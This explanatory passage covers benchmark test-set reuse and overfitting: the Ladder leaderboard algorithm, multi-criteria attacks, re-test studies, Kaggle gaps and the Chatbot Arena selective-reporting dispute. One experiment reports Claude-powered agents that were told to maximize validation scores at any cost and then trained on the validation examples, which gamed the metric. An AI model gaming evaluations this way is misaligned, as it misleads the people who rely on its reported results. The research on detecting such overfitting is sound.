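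Blum and Hardt also designed a version that needs no preset step. A new submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. They ran the boosting attack against this version and against Kaggle's method, with 4,000 labels. Kaggle's scores became strongly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed within the range expected from picking the best of k random lists. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker sees only about log k useful scores. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed.

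In return, the Ladder does not provide an accurate score for every submission. A participant whose model falls short does not learn by how much, and a real improvement smaller than the step is not reported. The Ladder also avoids the n² limit this way, because that limit applies to algorithms that must answer every query accurately.

The guarantee weakens if one participant opens several accounts and combines the feedback from them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of for each team, which removes the need to assume one account per competitor.

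*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces the error from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms, by adding noise to both the comparison and the released score. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as much data, rather than eight times as much. The paper also describes a stronger attack on the original Ladder. An attacker who already knows some of the labels can get them wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few at a time. Each random list then looks like an improvement, so the Ladder keeps releasing scores. In simulations, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the resulting bias.

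Blum and Hardt suggest that their result may also explain why adaptive reuse sometimes does little damage in practice. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best score are in effect following the Ladder algorithm.

### Benchmarks with many winners

That explanation assumes a single ranking, but many language-model benchmarks score several tasks separately, and users can weight the tasks differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder can then lose most of its protection, because many more models can rank first under some weighting.

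In one of their examples, three models arrive in turn with these errors on two tasks: 0.1 and 0.9 for the first, 0.4 and 0.4 for the second, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the third. If the tasks have equal weight, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 0.4 instead of 0.5. If only the second task counts, the third model beats both with an error of 0.1. All three models have been the best at some point, and each new winner is a reason to release more information through the leaderboard.

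The number of models that can take the lead in this way, each by a clear margin, grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi used this to work out how large a test set must be, in the worst case, to keep the best score accurate under every weighting. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size is of order log k, as it is for models fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the required size rises to order √k, the same as for answering every adaptive query. Increasing k from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log k by 1.5 but √k by 10.

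The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard hides the scores and reveals only which model is approximately the best under the requested weighting. Restricting the weightings helps much more. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

Allouah and Duchi tested the danger on real data by attacking saved results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose two real models with complementary strengths and built thousands of routers that each randomly assigned every prompt to one of the two. They submitted these routers and combined the ones that scored well into a final router by majority vote, much as in wacky boosting.

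The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback revealed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. They counted the final router as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused test set but not on held-out data. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner.

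| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out data. The difference between the two kinds of feedback was greatest on HELM Lite, where Pareto feedback revealed the scores of about 13,000 random routers per trial and scalar feedback revealed almost none. On the other three benchmarks, scalar feedback still produced a false winner in more than half of the trials, even though it revealed the scores of only about two random routers per trial.

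On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a point before releasing any scores lowered the false-winner rate to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Larger margins lowered the rate further but eventually also hid real improvements.

All of these were deliberate attacks, with 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same weakness affects ordinary model development.

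## How much overfitting real benchmarks and leaderboards show

Ordinary researchers seem to overfit real test sets far less than a deliberate attacker could. The evidence needs careful reading, because a model can score lower on new data than on the public test set for three reasons. Its developers may have selected models or settings that happened to suit the test items. The new data may be harder, so that even an unbiased score would fall. Or the training data may have contained the test items (contamination), and the model may have memorized the answers.

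Of the three, only selection is the optimizer's curse, but the other two can look much like it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a test in which the language model GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. A gap that large suggests that the model had memorized the older problems.

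### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, often directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labeling instructions. They scored models from the past decade on both the old and new test sets. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

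Let A be a model's true accuracy on data like the old test set and B its true accuracy on data like the new one. The drop then has three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score).

The first bracket is score inflation, the second is the change in the data, and the third is the sampling error of the new test set, usually within about 1 point. Nobody can tell inflation from a change in the data using a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared the drop across models. Later models came after more years of tuning on the same images. If tuning had inflated their scores, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images.

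Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The models' rankings hardly changed between the old and new test sets.

To test whether a change in the data could explain the drop, the researchers made three versions of the new ImageNet set. All the images were correctly labeled, but the versions differed in what share of paid workers had picked each image as an example of its class. On the version where that share averaged 93%, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. On the version where it averaged 73%, they scored 12 points lower. Small differences in this share can therefore move scores by as much as the observed drop. This isn't evidence that they caused the drop, because the 73% version was the closest match to the original images, which averaged 71%.

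Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their design would miss score inflation that was the same for every model. It could also miss inflation that grew slowly, because among models that are mostly right, a harder test tends to lower the scores of weaker ones more. This widens the lead of later models and could hide a small amount of overfitting.

### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid this difficulty because the old and new data come from the same pool. Kaggle randomly splits the test examples into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which part each belongs to. During the competition they see only their public scores, and at the end the private scores decide the winner. Because the split is random, any systematic gap between the two scores must come from selection on the public part.

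*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was under 2 percentage points, and public scores were too low about as often as too high. Five competitions had larger gaps, but all of them had very little test data or a split that was not random, including one whose whole test set came from recordings of seven people.

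The top submissions showed signs of mild overfitting. Among the best 10% of submissions in the four largest competitions, public scores were about 1 point too high in one competition and about 1 point too low in another. The researchers also calculated that large gaps were more common than random splitting alone would produce. This excess was largest among the top 10% and smallest among teams' first submissions.

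Overfitting would produce that order, but adaptive reuse need not be the cause. Roelofs and colleagues ranked submissions by public score, so the top 10% would include some that scored well by chance even if nobody had used earlier scores. Many submissions are also similar, so chance affects their scores in similar ways. In a competition with nearly 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

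An average over thousands of submissions can also hide overfitting by a few leaders. In a competition to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, one team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its results had a sharp peak on the public data that did not appear on the private data.

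Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. With that many examples, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 0.4 percentage points, so chance adds little to the selected model's score.

### Why reuse does so little damage

Reused test sets may show little overfitting because models make similar errors, as Recht and colleagues saw among networks on CIFAR-10. But Mania and colleagues calculated that on ImageNet this similarity let the test set support only about four times as many models as it otherwise could. Researchers may also respond only to clear gains, as in the Ladder. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favor either explanation.

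Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea that successful methods have short descriptions. A researcher may see thousands of scores, but the method they choose can often be described briefly, for example by a type of network, a training algorithm and a few settings. Relatively few methods have such short descriptions, so the bound for models fixed in advance can cover all of them.

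Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can start again without any memory of what it learned from a test set. Bertran and colleagues ran an experiment on eight datasets, which included tables, text, photographs and image generation, using agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus.

1. An "explorer" agent edits a training program, trains a model and receives its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds.
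2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, another agent reads its notes and describes the method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. A fresh agent receives this prompt and the training data, but no validation data or earlier code, and trains its own model.

The fresh agents came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Without a prompt, fresh agents did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so they needed the prompt to match its later gains. The explorer's own validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets.

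However, the reproduction test is too coarse to detect mild overfitting. At an accuracy of 94%, its 5% tolerance is 4.7 points, well above the 1-point gaps among top Kaggle submissions. The formal guarantee is also loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of 19 points for a 32-token prompt.

The close match between validation and holdout scores is stronger evidence, but only about overfitting by the explorer itself. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two sets were halves of the standard public test data. Claude has probably learned from years of published research on those images, and any overfitting in that research would raise both scores equally.

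In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, its holdout results matched or slightly exceeded those of the explorer that saw full scores. This fits the idea that researchers can do well by responding only to improvements, although these agents learned of every improvement, however small.

One-bit feedback also gives a more useful guarantee. With at most 50 models and seven records, a calculation suited to accuracy scores gave margins of error of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0 to 1.9 points.

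Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the validation score no matter what. For some tasks they also used much smaller validation sets, such as 200 images for CIFAR-10. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of those 38 results to within 5%, and they also failed on 6 of the other 64.

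The explorers made these gains by training on the validation examples, which is contamination rather than selection. The experiment shows that a short prompt does not carry memorized answers. It is weaker evidence about whether the same check would catch a developer who gained a point or two by trying many models.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many models, publish the best score and keep the others secret. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The platform turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each model a strength and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

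strength(i) / (strength(i) + strength(j)).

On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Companies could withhold the scores of variants they did not release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

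This practice can inflate a score even if no model is changed in response to earlier scores. A company could finish all 27 variants before the first vote and still benefit from picking the highest score, as in the example of 20 equally good models. The bound for models fixed in advance still applies, but readers can use it only if they know how many models the company tried.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of noise by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

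The gains were larger in the researchers' simulations, but the paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the platform, then called LMArena, rejected the 100-point figure. It said the figure came from random draws whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also wrote, "Any non-trivial boost in Arena score has to come from substantial model improvements." An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation combined the effect of choosing a better model with the effect of choosing a lucky score, which is the only one of the two that is score inflation.

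That distinction is correct, and it makes the 50- and 100-point figures poor estimates of inflation. But 11 points can still matter on a leaderboard where four models fit within 17 points. LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than their margins of error allow. But a company exploits noise of that size when it publishes only its best result.

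LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so "selection bias quickly goes to zero". The speed of this decline depends on the number of new votes. If the platform pools old and new votes, a score inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes will still be inflated by about 5.5 after 3,000 more.

The platform, now called Arena, still lets companies privately test multiple variants before release and withdraw them, under the April 2026 rules set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes. This addresses most of the inflation if readers take the label seriously. The rules do not require companies to disclose how many variants they tested, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only the released model's score goes on the public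 leaderboard.

Llama 4 also raised the problem that the model scored on a leaderboard may differ from the one the public receives. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". New votes cannot correct the score in that case. For models that appear on Arena before their general release, the 2026 rules therefore require written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical.

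### What organizers do

A final private test set, like Kaggle's, prevents participants from adapting to the scores that decide the winner. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, found that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboards, so it uses the private ones. The winner's private score is still somewhat inflated because it is the highest of many.

A private test set also loses its protection against overfitting if organizers keep reporting scores on it. ARC Prize, which runs competitions based on abstract reasoning puzzles, has acknowledged giving participants roughly 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. Even for 10,000 models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 25 points on a test that small. Participants could also adapt their later submissions to the scores they had seen.

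Fresh test items protect against reuse and contamination, as long as developers have not seen them. But new items may be easier or harder than the old ones, as Recht and colleagues found, so organizers need to run the older models on the new items before comparing scores.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping test items secret while publishing what the test measures and how its designers checked that it works. Secrecy makes contamination less likely but does not rule it out. Testing a commercial model on its developer's servers requires sending the questions to the developer, who could store them and later train on them.

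Submission limits slow adaptive reuse, but they don't stop developers from scoring models on their own computers whenever the test labels are public. Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting that they question whether limiting reuse makes much difference in practice, but their evidence is weakest for small test sets, where limits matter most.

Developers can address selective reporting by disclosing how many variants they tried, which lets readers estimate how much luck contributed to the best score. If they publish every score, readers can also estimate how much the variants really differ and shrink the best score accordingly. Singh and colleagues ask Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit how many a company can test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena could enforce both rules because it runs the tests itself. When developers run their own tests,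 readers have to trust them to report how many variants they tried.
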